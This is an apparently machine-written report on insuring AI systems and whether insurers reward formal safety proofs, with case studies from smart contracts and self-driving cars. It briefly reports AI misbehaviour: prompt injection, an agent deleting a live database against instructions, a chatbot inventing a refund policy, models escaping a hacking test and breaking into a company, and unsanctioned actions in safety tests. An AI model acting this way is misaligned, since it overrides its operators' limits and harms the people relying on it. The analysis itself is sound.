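The bookkeeping firm's $308,000 premium is about 3 percent of its $10 million in cover. That is at the top of the range Trout gives for technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers losses that a firm's product or service causes its clients. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the cover, or at most $50,000 for $10 million. The table shows both premiums under two discounts, the 25 percent assumed in the earlier example and the 40 percent reported for nuclear plants.

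| Yearly premium | 25 percent discount | 40 percent discount |
|---|---|---|
| $308,000 | $77,000 | $123,000 |
| $50,000 | $12,500 | $20,000 |

None of these discounts would pay for the $150,000 proof, but they might pay for a cheaper one. Verifying a program as long as xv6 would cost about $29,000 at the $4,300 per thousand lines that Milnes reported for textbook algorithms. Even the smallest discount in the table would cover that in under two and a half years, provided the program rarely changed. At the rate Milnes calculated for seL4, verifying the same program would cost $5.6 million, which none of these discounts would repay. A discount is therefore likely to pay only for proofs about small, stable components, such as a sandbox that stays the same when the firm replaces the model inside it.

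The firm might again try to qualify with the trivial $20,000 proof. An insurer that gave it the $77,000 discount would lose money, because it would save only $10,000 a year in claims. The insurer therefore has a better reason than a legislature to read the specification, if the policy is large enough to justify the expense.

Trout and colleagues urge underwriters to charge less when an AI agent has stronger technical guarantees against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to make the agent misbehave. Some defenses try to spot suspicious text, but an inventive attacker can get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, give a stronger guarantee by separating the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that certain attacks can't work at all. That guarantee still depends on the code following the design, which a formal proof could establish.

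Making a proof a condition of coverage could have more effect than offering a discount for one. Suppose the firm earns $400,000 a year from clients who require it to have insurance, and no insurer will cover it without the $150,000 proof. Buying the proof would then be an easy decision, though the $1 million proof would still cost more than that business is worth. Insurers could require multi-factor authentication because it was cheap, any company could buy it, and it stopped a common kind of attack. No insurer could reasonably demand a proof from every customer while each firm had to commission its own.

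Gaps in insurance can also encourage proofs. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance covers only 28 percent of an insured company's losses in the average breach. If the bookkeeping firm's policy were equally limited, a proof that prevented $120,000 of losses a year would save the firm the uninsured 72 percent, or $86,400. That is more than the $77,000 discount it would get with full cover, and the insurer wouldn't need to know about the proof.

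An insurer's discount may be most promising as an incentive for the company that supplies the sandbox. The supplier could pay for the $150,000 proof once and sell the verified sandbox to many deployers. If each deployer saved $12,500 on its insurance, twelve deployers' savings would cover the cost of the proof. The insurer would need to pay an expert to read only one specification, and could then check that each customer was running the verified version.

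## Insurance for AI systems: exclusions, new cover and what underwriters measure

A firm can get an insurance discount for a safety proof only if it can buy cover for its AI system. During 2026, many ordinary business insurers got permission to exclude AI from their policies, while a few insurers and specialist firms expanded the AI cover they sell.

### Silent cover and exclusions

Most cover for AI is "silent", meaning that a general business policy doesn't mention AI but its wording may be broad enough to include harm that AI causes. Trout and colleagues put more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. Insurers don't charge extra for a risk they haven't noticed, so they have no extra charge to discount when a firm reduces that risk.

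A firm with silent cover may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a February 2026 ruling in which a Delaware judge found that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. A court could reach a similar result if the bookkeeping firm's agent paid a forged invoice and the firm's policy had been written with human bookkeepers in mind.

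Insurers can remove doubt about whether a policy covers AI by excluding it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions this year, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

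W.R. Berkley has the broadest wording, which would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A plaintiff could trigger this exclusion just by mentioning AI in the complaint. A safety proof would make no difference, because the exclusion would apply however well the system works.

A deployer without insurance can't expect the model's developer to pay instead. Except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the bookkeeping firm paid OpenAI $60,000 a year, it could recover at most $60,000 of a $10 million loss.

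### Policies written for AI

CSIS describes several products that name AI as a covered risk, although it gives limits for only two of these:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | A model that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Not given |
| AXA XL, since 2024 | Data poisoning, rights infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act, for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models | Not given |
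| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI systems certified against its own standard | $50 million |

These limits would be ample for the bookkeeping firm but not for a leading AI developer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

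Neither CSIS nor Trout and colleagues give prices for these policies, though the latter call them expensive. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for explicit cover of generative AI. A 10 percent surcharge on a $50,000 policy would be $5,000 a year. If an insurer waived the entire surcharge in return for a proof, the firm would still have to cover nearly all of the proof's $150,000 cost.

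Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June.

### After the summer's incidents

On July 10, 2026, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting an exclusion for AI agents. Six days later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were responsible. CSIS, whose account runs to early August, presents the planned exclusion as the insurance market's reaction to the incident. The incident may have strengthened the case for the exclusion, but it didn't cause it, since drafting was under way before the break-in was disclosed.

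The break-in exposed a gap in existing policies. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Insurers have few claims to help them estimate how often agents misbehave, but they can count failures in tests like these.

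### Test scores in place of claims records

Trout and colleagues build their method of underwriting AI agents around such tests. Their lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. His co-authors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that claims records will always lag behind AI, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. They propose a schematic formula for the premium:

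premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × shared-risk loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from similar incidents that didn't involve AI and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. They estimate probability from performance evaluations, which measure how often the system fails in conditions like those it will face in use. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system.

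Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bookkeeping agent makes 100,000 payments a year. Evaluations suggest that it pays a false invoice once in every 10,000 payments, at an average loss of $20,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The insurer takes off 10 percent for good access controls, then adds 20 percent because financial work is risky and 10 percent in case many customers' agents fail at once. Applied in turn, these adjustments bring the total to $237,600. A profit margin of 10 percent of the premium brings the premium to $264,000.

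Before quoting a price, an underwriter would ask what the agent can do without human approval, which files and accounts it can reach, and who manages its risks. The underwriter might also look for good practices such as the "rule of two", under which an agent has at most two of three powers: reading input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The bookkeeping agent would break this rule if it could read emailed invoices, see clients' accounts and send payments.

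Trout and colleagues do not include formal verification among the features they would rate, in either their chapter on selecting risks or the one on pricing. They come closest when they advise insurers to charge less for designs such as CaMeL, which make certain attacks impossible. An underwriter who followed their advice would check that the bookkeeping firm restricts its agent's access, but would not know how to rate a proof that the restriction always works.

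Insurers could later add proofs to a rating schedule. American property insurers use a schedule that scores a community's fire service from 0 to 105.5 points, based on its equipment, training and water supply, and they charge less where the score is high. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents. A verified sandbox could earn points on it, but someone would first have to decide how many.

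### AIUC-1 and monitoring

An insurer can save work by relying on an audit against a published standard. AIUC wrote one for AI agents, AIUC-1, and CSIS reports that AIUC sells insurance only to firms certified against it. To keep the certificate, a firm must repeat tests every quarter and reach set scores. The standard also specifies safeguards, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources to reduce false statements.

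Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives and find that only AIUC-1 requires minimum test scores. Trout and two of the colleagues work for the company that owns AIUC-1, a conflict of interest that the group discloses. The group also acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than broader standards and changes more often. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

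After selling a policy, the insurer would at first audit the customer frequently, giving it time to fix any problems before its premium changed. Later, cloud companies and model developers could report directly to the insurer which model version the customer uses, whether its content filters are on and how often its agent takes risky actions. They could also confirm that the customer still runs the sandbox version that was proven correct.

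Cyber insurance offers some evidence that close supervision reduces insurers' losses. The quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios have paid out an average of 29 percent of premiums in claims over eight years, and the gap between them and the worst quarter widened in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues argue that better pricing alone can't explain such large differences. But insurers with low losses may also have attracted safer customers.

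### Why a proof is hard to price

A safety proof covers one property of a system, but insurance claims involving AI arise in many ways. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. A verified sandbox that gave the agent no access to live data would have prevented this. It would not have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honor. That case cost 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. With so little data and such a wide range of losses, an insurer can't say what share of future losses a given proof would prevent.

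That share determines the discount. If failures that the sandbox prevents make up 60 percent of the bookkeeping firm's expected losses, the proof should cut a premium of $264,000 by about $158,000. If they make up 5 percent, it should cut the premium by only about $13,000. A cautious insurer will assume a share near 5 percent.

The model inside the sandbox also changes. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) studied policies for medical AI models that become less accurate as patients and equipment change. In their simulation of breast cancer screening, it was best to retrain the model and renew the policy after about 25 months if accuracy declined slowly, and after less than a year if it declined quickly. Losses not covered by a theorem about the sandbox's code may grow even though the theorem remains true.

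Many customers share one model, so they may all make claims at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the business market for access to such models. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why signing up more customers does not solve this problem. If a shared failure has probability q in a given year, the standard deviation of the average claim never falls below

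√(q(1 − q)) × (average loss with a shared failure − average loss without one)

Suppose each customer loses $10,000 in an ordinary year, but there is a 1 percent chance that a defect in the shared model raises every customer's loss to $1 million. The expected loss is $19,900 per customer, and the standard deviation stays around $98,500 per customer even with a million customers. The insurer must hold capital to cover the bad year and charge for it.

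A verified sandbox could reduce this risk because its proof holds no matter which model runs inside it. If it limited the loss in a bad year to $400,000 per customer, the standard deviation would fall to about $39,000. But if every customer used the same sandbox, a mistake in its specification would be another failure they all shared.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that come from failures of the underlying model. With that exclusion, a proof could weaken the insurance claim of the firm that paid for it. If the bookkeeping firm can prove that its own software worked correctly, the insurer can argue more strongly that the model caused the loss and that the exclusion applies.

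### Where a proof beats loss data

Tests are a poor way to rule out rare failures. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make the bookkeeping agent write outside its folder and never succeed. They can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that performs 100,000 tasks a year could still write outside its folder up to about 100 times. Even that estimate assumes that real use resembles the tests, and an attacker will look for something the testers didn't try.

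A proof covers every case its specification describes, so if its assumptions hold, an insurer doesn't need past claims data to conclude that the failure it addresses will be very rare.

This suggests that an insurer might do better to sell separate cover for the proven property than to discount a general policy. Suppose it promised to pay up to $10 million if the agent destroyed records outside its folder. If it put the chance of a false assumption at 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected claims would be at most $1,000 a year. It could offer this cover cheaply without knowing how often unverified agents destroy records, which it would need to know to calculate a discount.

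The policy would do little for the bookkeeping firm's finances, because it covers something that almost never happens. It might still help the firm win clients who worry about their records and whose other suppliers' policies all exclude AI. But a careful client would notice that the policy doesn't cover forged invoices.

### Making a technical setting a condition of cover

Insurers could also require a particular technical property. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose this for AI systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mammogram needs a closer look. The system gives each image a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Under their proposed policy, the insurer would set the threshold.

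Developers often choose the threshold that gives the most correct answers. In the simulated screening program, only 0.8 percent of women have cancer, so a system can be more than 99 percent accurate by calling almost everyone healthy. The most accurate threshold flags 0.01 percent of images and finds about 1 percent of cancers, while the insurer's threshold flags 15.9 percent of images and finds 67 percent of cancers.

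The insurer chooses the threshold that minimizes the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, since missed cancers can lead to very large claims. With the most accurate threshold, that loss is 77 percent higher in the screening simulation and 297 percent higher in a second simulation, of women who already have symptoms or suspicious results.

Not every firm benefits from the condition. In the second simulation, a firm that had been maximizing accuracy gains more than the worst-case loss that remains under the insurer's threshold. A screening firm that had chosen its threshold to minimize average losses ends up slightly worse off, because the extra false alarms cost it more than the reduction in risk is worth. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore recommend letting some firms choose their threshold.

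The model behind these results assumes that the insurer can see and enforce the threshold. The threshold that is best for the insured firm may also not be best for patients. In the second simulation, it flags 71 percent of the women although only 15 percent have cancer, so many women without cancer face the worry and discomfort of further tests.

An insurer can check a proof by computer, just as it can check the threshold. But a firm can change a threshold by editing one number, while the bookkeeping firm would have to spend $150,000 on its proof. Requiring a proof would therefore have to bring a correspondingly larger benefit.

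### Pricing agents by their activity records

Xu and colleagues propose pricing each job an agent does based on the record of its actions, the customer's business and the value of what the agent could damage. Their method scores every action on five features, such as how much it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. An action that only reads a file scores zero because there is nothing to undo.

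In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 jobs, a single price for all customers of the same product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job. Pricing by activity record reduced the average error to $569. The single price undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000 and overcharged customers with small potential losses by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, and in a real market those overcharged customers would leave.

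The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because the losses used to test the method were estimated with rules that use many of the same features as the prices. Xu and colleagues applied these fixed rules to public incidents because there are no insurance claims to test against. In a review of 300 records, 295 of the resulting labels were accepted, which shows that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

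Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because they only determine who pays. Those losses fell when the same records triggered a human review or another safeguard before a risky action. On 1,000 real records from coding agents, this cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. It required reviewing 18.8 percent of the jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers had to examine 51.3 percent for the same reduction.

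The method works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. An insurer needs many comparable jobs to set a price, and that number grows roughly in proportion to how many features describe what the agent might do. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers can't price an unrestricted general-purpose agent this way. They don't mention formal proofs, but a verified sandbox would suit their method because it would guarantee that the agent stays within the permissions on which the insurer based its price.

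### A compulsory mutual for frontier developers

Policies for bookkeeping agents do not cover a catastrophe that a frontier developer causes. Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. His mandate would leave routine harms to the existing market and should encourage the developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together, like the one that insures American nuclear plants.

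He would also bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up captives. A developer that insured itself this way would satisfy the law without any outsider examining its safety or sharing the cost of an accident.

Requiring developers to carry insurance could give them a reason to buy safety proofs. In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion in assets had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $50 billion in harm. A proof that removed 60 percent of the risk saved the developer only $600,000 a year, so it refused to pay $2 million for one. If the law required $20 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims, and the proof would cut that by $12 million. Even if the insurer passed on only a quarter of that saving, the developer would save $3 million and buy the proof.

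A mutual might go further and pay for the proof itself. A single developer has little reason to pay for a verified containment system that its rivals could copy, but all members of a mutual would benefit because they pay for one another's accidents. Like the nuclear insurers, the mutual could also afford experts to read the specifications. For now, though, it could reward only proofs about the software around a model.

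Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments create the conditions for it. He also considers the objection that a mandate would crowd out direct safety regulation.

### What CSIS wants governments to do

The CSIS report makes four recommendations, all of which also depend on public authorities. Fathom funded the report. This nonprofit developed the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and sponsored SB 813.

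The first is a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously, as American pilots report near-misses, and the law would require them to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. The database would help insurers decide how much a proof should lower premiums. With enough reports about bookkeeping agents, for example, an insurer could estimate how much of the damage came from failures that a verified sandbox prevents.

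Second, state insurance regulators should meet with federal agencies to decide how broad AI exclusions may be, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, began doing something similar for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers would probably respond by excluding AI, but customers would at least know whether their policies covered it.

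The third recommendation is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modeled on the nuclear industry's layered cover. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund would provide tens of billions more. The government would pay only for losses above that, so that insurers and developers would still lose money in an accident. Congress would prepare the plan now but wait for better loss data before setting its terms.

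Finally, governments should license IVOs and speed up work on the standards they use. Weil objects that developers would choose lenient IVOs. CSIS replies that insurers have a reason to ignore lenient IVOs, because an insurer that relies on one puts its own money at risk. This reply is convincing only where insurers sell substantial cover, so it is weak for catastrophes, which most policies exclude.

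An IVO could make it cheaper for insurers to reward proofs by reading a specification once and publishing its assessment, so that each insurer could decide on a discount without hiring its own expert. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could use existing powers to encourage insurers to charge less for certified systems. A proof would lower the premium only if the certification standard gave credit for it.

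## Smart contracts: formal proofs and loss cover in one market

AI insurers have not yet settled what a formal proof is worth. In the smart contract market, both proofs and loss cover have been available for years. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Developers combine contracts into protocols, which offer services such as lending or currency exchange. Developers generally don't have to prove anything about the code, but many pay for proofs anyway, and users can buy cover in case a protocol fails.

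### Why developers buy proofs

The lending protocol Morpho has a page, *Formal Verifications*, that lists what has been proven about its contracts, when, and with which tool. The exchange Balancer had worked with the verification firm Certora for four years when thieves robbed it in 2025. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Balancer combined formal verification with repeated audits and rewards for outsiders who reported bugs.

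Proofs are easier to produce for smart contracts than for most software. Contracts tend to be small because users pay for every computation they run. Many of the important properties can also be stated in a sentence. For example, swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with. Developers often can't change a contract once it is running, or need a vote of the protocol's members to do so. This makes bugs harder to fix, but it also keeps a proof valid for longer.

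The losses are also sudden and public. When an attacker robbed the lending protocol Euler in March 2023, deposits fell from $264 million to $10 million and the price of Euler's token more than halved, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*. Most of the stolen money belonged to users, but the developers lost nearly all their business. The risk of such a loss gives developers a reason to buy proofs even if no court would hold them liable.

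### How Nexus Mutual and Sherlock set prices

Nexus Mutual sells cover mainly to a protocol's users. Its members stake the mutual's own token in pools that back particular protocols, and their stakes help pay claims. An advisory board sets a starting price for each protocol, and each pool's manager sets a target price, which is the lowest the pool will accept. After that, the price depends on demand:

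price = the higher of (price after the last purchase − 0.5 points × days since then) and the target price

Each purchase raises the price by 0.2 percentage points for every 1 percent of the pool's capacity it uses. In an example from Nexus Mutual, a purchase that uses 15 percent of capacity raises the yearly price from 2.5 percent of the amount covered to 5.5 percent. If nobody bought for three days, the price would fall to 4 percent, assuming the target price was no higher. A year of cover for $1 million would therefore cost $25,000 before the purchase, $55,000 just after it and $40,000 three days later, although the code had not changed.

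The formula has no term for an audit or a proof, though a pool manager who reads a proof may choose to lower the target price. Nexus Mutual's *Lower Price, Same Industry Leading Cover* lists yearly prices for 11 protocols, from 0.11 to 0.81 percent of the amount covered. Covering $1 million in the exchange Uniswap v3 costs 0.16 percent, or $1,600 a year. The mutual attributes these prices to the protocols' track records and its own actuarial model, and does not mention proofs.

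Discounts for proofs would save little. Nexus Mutual (2026) reports earning about $5.7 million in cover fees in 2025. Even if every protocol qualified for a 25 percent discount, the total would be $1.4 million, enough to buy nine proofs at the $150,000 that the bookkeeping firm pays. The savings would go to the users who buy cover, but developers would pay for the proofs, so developers would gain only if cheaper cover attracted more deposits.

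Sherlock audits developers' code before selling them cover. Stakers provide the money for claims and receive a share of the premiums. In the early model, the experts who reviewed the code also advised on the price. One of Sherlock's coverage agreements let the firm refuse cover if its auditors were uncomfortable with what they found.

A later product, Sherlock Shield, limits a protocol's cover by a published rule. Sherlock gives one point for each medium-severity flaw its audit finds and five for each high-severity flaw, then multiplies the total by a factor for the type of audit. A private audit that finds one high-severity flaw scores 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 points, which limits cover to $150,000. With a score of zero, the limit is $500,000. The score doesn't count proofs, but a developer who found the flaw while attempting a proof could fix it before the audit and qualify for the higher limit.

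Nexus Mutual is a discretionary mutual, not a regulated insurer, so buyers rely on its judgment about whether to pay. Members used to vote on claims, but a 2025 reform gave that job to a group of known experts. The mutual is now seeking approval to offer regulated insurance as well. Its current cover pays for users' own losses without a lawsuit, so a safe harbor for developers would not distort its price.

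### Euler: a missing check and a missing proof

An attacker took about $197 million from the lending protocol Euler on 13 March 2023, according to Euler Labs (2024), the protocol's developer. Borrowers on Euler had to post collateral worth more than their debts. If an account fell short, anyone could liquidate it by taking over debt and receiving collateral at a discount. The donateToReserves function let users give collateral to the protocol without checking whether their remaining collateral still covered their debts.

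Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has $110 of collateral and $100 of debt, and donates $30 of the collateral, leaving $80 against the $100 of debt. The attacker then uses a second account to liquidate the first, taking the $80 of collateral but only $64 of the debt, for a gain of $16. The attacker started with $10 more than they owed, so their profit is $6. The protocol is left with $36 of debt that nobody will repay, and only the $30 donation to set against it. The real attacker did this on a much larger scale with flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

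Euler's developers had added the function in July 2022 as part of a fix for a much smaller bug. Sherlock audited the fix and missed the problem. Euler Labs mentions an audit of the new function but no formal proof, so the loss is not an example of a proof that failed. Omniscia, another of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of its reviews, according to CryptoPotato.

A programmer who reconstructed the attack, anajuliabit, pointed out that Euler's documentation already contained the right specification, a rule against any action that left an account with more risk-adjusted debt than assets. None of Euler's tests checked it. Anyone who had tried to prove the rule for the new function would have found the missing check, so this looks like an adoption gap even in a market where proofs are common. Euler's developers later used formal verification, and Certora's *The Holy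 Grail* describes a proof of a key property of the protocol's second version.

Cover paid for very little of the loss. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Euler had up to $7 million of cover from Sherlock, but a limit tied to the size of the staking pool reduced the payment to $4.5 million. Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* records another $2.39 million paid on nine claims by Euler's users. The mutual also paid Sherlock $1 million under a separate policy, which covered part of Sherlock's payout. Euler and its users received about $6.9 million in total, or 3.5 percent of what the attacker took.

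The users recovered their money because the attacker gave it back. Euler Labs puts the returned assets at about $240 million, more than the original loss because the price of ether, the main currency involved, had risen. Nexus Mutual had paid claims to nine people, and eight of them then agreed to repay the mutual.

Sherlock insured the code it audited, so it had the incentive Weil wants AI assessors to have, but it still missed the flaw. However, its $4.5 million payment was only about 2 percent of the loss. An assessor with so little at stake has much less reason to pay for a proof than the people whose money the contract holds.

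### Balancer: a proof of the wrong properties

Balancer is the more direct test of formal verification. On 3 November 2025, attackers stole funds from the second version of its exchange. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, put the loss at $128.64 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and says about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

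Balancer's users put tokens into pools where others can trade them, and receive pool tokens that represent their shares. In 2022 Certora proved two properties of the type of pool that the thieves later attacked:

- Users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create new pool tokens without increasing the pool's assets.

These properties stop anyone from creating shares out of nothing. The thieves instead reduced what each existing share was worth, which neither property forbids.

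The attackers exploited a rounding error. When a trader asked for an amount of a token, the pool converted the amount to a common scale and rounded it down before calculating what the trader owed. If a trader takes tokens worth 9.9 units, the pool rounds this to 9 and the trader underpays by about 9 percent. In a trade of a billion units, the same error would be too small to matter, and a comment in the code said its impact was "expected to be minimal".

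The thieves made the rounding error large enough to exploit by first withdrawing most of the tokens in the pool. Balancer let them pay for these with pool tokens they did not yet have, as long as they settled the debt by the end of the transaction. With few tokens left in the pool, rounding made up a large part of each trade, and a series of trades pushed down the price of the pool tokens. The thieves then bought the pool tokens they owed at the reduced price and kept the difference.

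Certora now says that checking either of two further properties would have exposed the flaw: that swapping a token and then swapping back never produces a gain, or that no user's action reduces the value of a pool token. Certora sells formal verification, so it has an interest in blaming the choice of properties rather than the method. But its explanation fits the way the theft worked, and it is candid about its own part. It had also replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with a simpler model to make the proofs manageable, and it warns that such simplification can hide small rounding errors.

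Another reviewer, the security firm Trail of Bits, had reported the rounding problem in October 2021 while examining a different type of pool, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). It could not tell whether anyone could exploit the problem, so it marked the severity as "undetermined" and recommended more testing. In September 2022 it reviewed the pools that thieves later attacked, but the library containing the arithmetic was outside the agreed scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) add that their firm, OpenZeppelin, had audited Balancer's code before it contained the flaw.

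Nexus Mutual paid nothing for this loss. Turan, Szpak and colleagues, in *The Nexus Review*, classify it as a covered event but report that no member filed a claim, and Nexus Mutual's *Claims paid* lists no payments for this version of Balancer through mid-October 2026. Perhaps few of the victims had bought cover. Dune, a data company, puts the mutual's active cover across all protocols at $90 million to $130 million, about as much as was stolen in this single theft.

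Balancer's third version did not have the flaw. Certora checked the round-trip rule for it, but only on a simplified pool, because the full calculation was too complex for its software. Balancer's developers relied on extra tests for the rest. Even in a market well suited to formal verification, a property that can be stated in one sentence can be too hard to prove for the real program.

### What voluntary adoption leaves undone

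Two thefts cannot show whether verified contracts are safer on average. A comparison of verified, audited and unaudited contracts would have to account for how much money each contract holds, because thieves prefer large targets. Suppose verified contracts hold $100 million each and lose 1 percent of it a year, while unaudited ones hold $1 million each and lose 5 percent. The verified contracts would lose 20 times as much money per contract despite being safer. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the team, since developers who buy proofs tend to pay for audits and bug rewards too. Blockchains make the data easier to collect because the contracts and the thefts are public.

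A proof of the code also doesn't rule out losses from other causes. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from the protocol KelpDAO by compromising a computer outside the blockchain whose approval the contract relied on. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the contract did what its designers intended. Nexus Mutual's standard protocol cover includes failures of economic design, governance and outside data as well as code, so a proof of the code would justify a discount on only part of the price.

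The market has therefore led many developers to buy proofs without a mandate, a safe harbor or a published discount, but it has not ensured that they prove the most important properties. Cover providers could help. If Nexus Mutual or Sherlock had offered better terms only to exchanges that proved the round-trip rule, Balancer would have had a reason to attempt that proof in 2022. But the providers would have needed to know which rule to ask for, and Certora itself identified this one as decisive for Balancer's pools only after the theft.

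General-purpose AI lacks most of the conditions that made proofs attractive for smart contracts. No one has formally specified what counts as good behavior for it. Verification software already fails on the arithmetic in some contracts, and a large model is far bigger than a contract. Developers also replace their models often, whereas a contract may run unchanged for years.

Losses involving AI can also be harder to trace. Certora noticed the Balancer theft within half an hour, but the victim of a fraud that an AI agent helped commit may never learn which model was involved. Euler's depositors could punish its developers by moving their money elsewhere, whereas a stranger who pays an invoice forged with an AI agent's help has no deposit to withdraw. AI developers therefore feel less of the pressure that leads protocol developers to buy proofs.

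Small, stable components around a model, such as a program that checks the bookkeeping agent's payments, come closer to these conditions. A client would quickly notice a missing $10 million, and if the firm had to bear that loss, it might buy a proof of the payment checker for the same reasons Balancer bought its proofs.

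## Automated driving: a formal safety rule and the claims record

Someone hit by a self-driving car knows what harmed them, unlike some victims of AI-assisted fraud. Most places require cars to be insured, so crashes leave a record of claims. Developers of automated driving have offered insurers both this record and a mathematical safety rule, which makes it possible to see which one insurers give a discount for.

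### A rule for staying blameless

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a formal safety rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper acknowledges that no car can guarantee it will never crash, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can do nothing if another swerves into it. RSS instead aims to guarantee that the car will never cause a crash. It turns five commonsense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume others will yield, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

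For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another car is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the hardest the front car will brake

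The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops. Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 meters

If the gap shrinks below d, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous episode starts from a gap just large enough for the rear car to stop in time, so it ends without a collision, and the next episode also starts from a safe gap. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration limit that each one imposes and obeys the strictest. If every car follows the rules, there are no collisions.

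Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proof for human readers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formalized RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and proved that cars that obey RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. Its method also converts the formal model into Python code for simulations while preserving the proof.

The guarantee depends on the car detecting what is around it. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can obey RSS and still run the pedestrian over. Mobileye addressed this with separate sensor systems that check each other. If two systems each miss an object once in 30,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will miss it about once in a billion hours. But the errors might not be independent, since heavy fog might blind both systems at once. The guarantee also assumes that the brakes work and that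 other drivers stay within the formula's limits.

### How the rule would work in court

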